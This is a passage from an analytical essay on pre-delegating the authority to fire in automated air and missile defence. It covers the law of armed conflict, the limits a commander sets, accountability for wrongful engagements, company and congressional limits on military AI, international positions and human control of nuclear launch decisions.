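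Time pressure also affects the reviews done before a weapon is used. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of 28 September on defences against drones. Under the order, lawyers should complete weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. The order does not change the rules on operational use. Weighing delay is reasonable, since people at a base without defences can be killed while a review is pending. But a commander who delegates the decision to fire in advance relies on these reviews to know how the weapon can fail, and cannot check each shot later.

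### Meeting the law of armed conflict in advance

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on anyone who attacks:

- *Distinction.* Attack only combatants and military objectives. If it is doubtful whether something normally civilian, such as an airliner, has become a military objective, treat it as civilian.
- *Proportionality.* Do not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
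- *Precautions.* Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one.

The fullest statement of these duties is in the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic duties as binding. The protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so the duties also apply to a crew shooting at an incoming object.

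The protocol addresses most of its precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which leaves room for pre-delegation. A commander who switches on automatic fire decides on every engagement within the limits set. To do so lawfully, the commander must be able to foresee what those limits allow. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the situations in which an autonomous weapon may operate. If a commander confines a machine to a place where no shot it can take would cause excessive harm, the machine does not need to assess proportionality.

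These limits can go out of date within minutes, for example when an airport reopens, so the duty to call off an attack continues after the commander switches on automatic mode. A person has to keep checking that the conditions still hold, which is much more realistic than judging each track in two seconds.

### A ship's gun and an air route

A commander might set these limits for a gun on a ship in the open sea and for an automatic missile battery near a civilian air route:

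| Limit | Gun on a ship | Missile battery near an air route |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Close to the ship, away from the directions of other vessels | Outside the route and the approaches to the airport |
| Duration | While the ship is under threat | For a few minutes after a raid warning, unless renewed |
| Target type | Low, fast objects closing on the ship | Objects whose speed and path no airliner could match |
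| Conditions | No friendly helicopter returning | Working contact with air traffic control, or closed airspace |

The gun is the easier case because its intended target is a missile with nobody aboard, few civilians are usually nearby, and the ship may sink if the crew waits. But restricting what the gun tracks does not control where its shells land. On 25 February 1991, the day that Gloucester shot down the Silkworm, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of chaff, material that confuses radar. The frigate USS Jarrett's Phalanx gun, in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. A captain therefore has to block the gun from firing in certain directions as well as restrict its targets.

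Near the air route, the battery encounters far more civilian aircraft than missiles. Suppose an airliner passes every five minutes and the machine would wrongly fire at one in 1,000, with independent errors. If it stays in automatic mode for a day, 288 airliners pass and there is a 25% chance that it fires at at least one. If it operates automatically for only ten minutes after a raid warning, two airliners pass and the risk is 0.2%. Over 50 such warnings, the total risk is about 10%.

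The law does not set a maximum error rate, and an honest mistake is not automatically a violation. The test is whether the commander took the feasible precautions. Closing the route during a raid would remove most of the danger to airliners. On 8 January 2020, Iran left its airspace open while expecting an American attack, and one of its air defence crews shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. If the commander can neither close the route nor find a target type that excludes airliners, a human should have to approve each shot, even though some missiles may then get through. The loss formula gives the same answer when nearly all tracks are civilian, unless a missed missile would cause far more harm than a lost airliner.

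### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether an officer or a machine launches the missile. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. Such payments do not depend on finding an individual guilty.

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish. War crimes generally require intent, knowledge or, under some rules, recklessness. A machine legally has no guilty mind, and the people involved may not have expected its mistake. Department of Defense policy requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it does not settle how to divide the blame among them.

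The operator who was watching when the weapon fired is the most likely person to take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator absorbs blame for a system that he or she barely controlled. The Army board that wanted to reprimand an officer for not stopping the Patriot missile after launch came close to treating the officer this way.

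Defenders of pre-delegation reply that responsibility belongs higher in the chain of command. In the strict legal sense, command responsibility makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to act. This is hard to apply to a machine, because a machine cannot commit a crime. But militaries also hold commanders responsible in a broader sense for how their units use force. A commander who left a battery on automatic beside an open air route had time to consider that decision, and can fairly be held responsible for it even if they never saw the airliner on a screen.

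The reply works only if the commander knew how the weapon could fail. Before 2003, tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the warning did not reach the training courses. In such a case, much of the blame belongs to the people who knew and did not pass it on. A fair division would follow what each person could actually have changed:

| Who | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
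|---|---|---|
| Commander | Area, duration, targets and conditions | Setting limits too wide, or not changing them when conditions changed |
| Operator | The control that stops the weapon | Missing a mistake that a trained operator had time to stop |
| Developers and testers | Design, tests and warnings | Leaving a known fault in place or failing to report it |
| State | The force as a whole | Compensation, even if no individual was at fault |

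Investigators could test how much of the fault is the operator's by replaying the recorded engagement to 20 other trained operators, with the same display and time limit. If only one of them stops the shot, the fault lies mainly in the arrangement. The White House memorandum keeps commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties but does not assign responsibility for a wrongful machine engagement.

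### Limits set by a company or by Congress

In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. That dispute is the background to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). A ban on using Claude in these weapons is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows them if they meet its conditions.

The June memorandum firmly favored the military. It requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

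A company that could switch off a weapon during a battle would have a veto over its use without command authority or responsibility for the crew. This is a good reason to forbid remote shutdown, but a weaker reason to forbid contractual limits agreed beforehand, because the military can plan around them or buy from someone else. A developer may also want such limits because it knows its model is too unreliable for a given task. But a company's terms are a poor substitute for public rules, since they apply only to its own products and the company can change them.

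Congress could put some of those rules into law. A version of the annual defence bill would require human judgment without spelling out what that judgment has to involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and give Congress details of its safety testing. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who is behind some of the provisions, argued that lethal decisions "require a conscience, not just an algorithm". As of October, Congress had not agreed on the final bill for the 2027 fiscal year.

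Even a law that kept the vague standard could help, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but not a statute. The incident reports may be more useful than the wording on judgment. If they included near misses and the number of correct engagements, they would provide some of the error rates that accident investigations cannot.

### Allies, China and the UN talks

Britain's standard is close to the American one. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes a British defence publication of November 2024 that requires "appropriate human oversight". Wider British policy calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. Both countries let the amount of human involvement vary, so either could accept an automatic gun on a ship under attack, even though the British term "control" sounds stricter than the American "judgment".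 NATO's principles call for appropriate judgment and care, and for clear human responsibility.

China set out its position in a working paper for the UN talks in 2022. It described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons by five characteristics:

- They are lethal.
- They operate without human control throughout the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they start.
- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations.

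Under China's stated position, other autonomous weapons are acceptable if they remain under human control and people can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, the ban would cover very little, and weapons that kill indiscriminately are already illegal. The suspension requirement is more demanding and may be hard to meet in a two-second engagement. The stated position also does not show how China's forces would use such weapons.

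The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts was asked to draft elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In September 2025, 42 states declared that the group's draft was a good enough basis for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a few determined states can block an agreement that most others want.

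No decision by the conference could have changed the law for crews by December, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it and binds only the states that accept it. For now, a commander who pre-delegates the authority to fire has to follow the general law of armed conflict and national rules.

### Nuclear launch

Several states have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch, though they refuse to promise the same for air defence. In its 2022 nuclear posture review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

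The difference in treatment is easy to defend, because a ship that fires at a false missile track may kill an aircrew, while a state that launches nuclear missiles in response to one may start a war that kills millions. A president may have only minutes to decide, but the ability to strike back after an attack makes it less necessary to act on the first warning. A false alarm is still dangerous with a human in charge, since that person depends on sensor data. The American commitment therefore covers the information that reaches the president as well as the launch.

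These are political commitments, and no inspection system verifies them. The White House memorandum of June 2026 does not mention nuclear weapons, but it rescinds the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and the associated guidance, which had forbidden agencies to remove the human from nuclear decisions. The 2026 memorandum also orders a classified annex, which may contain a replacement for that prohibition. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal Congress's declaration, in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.
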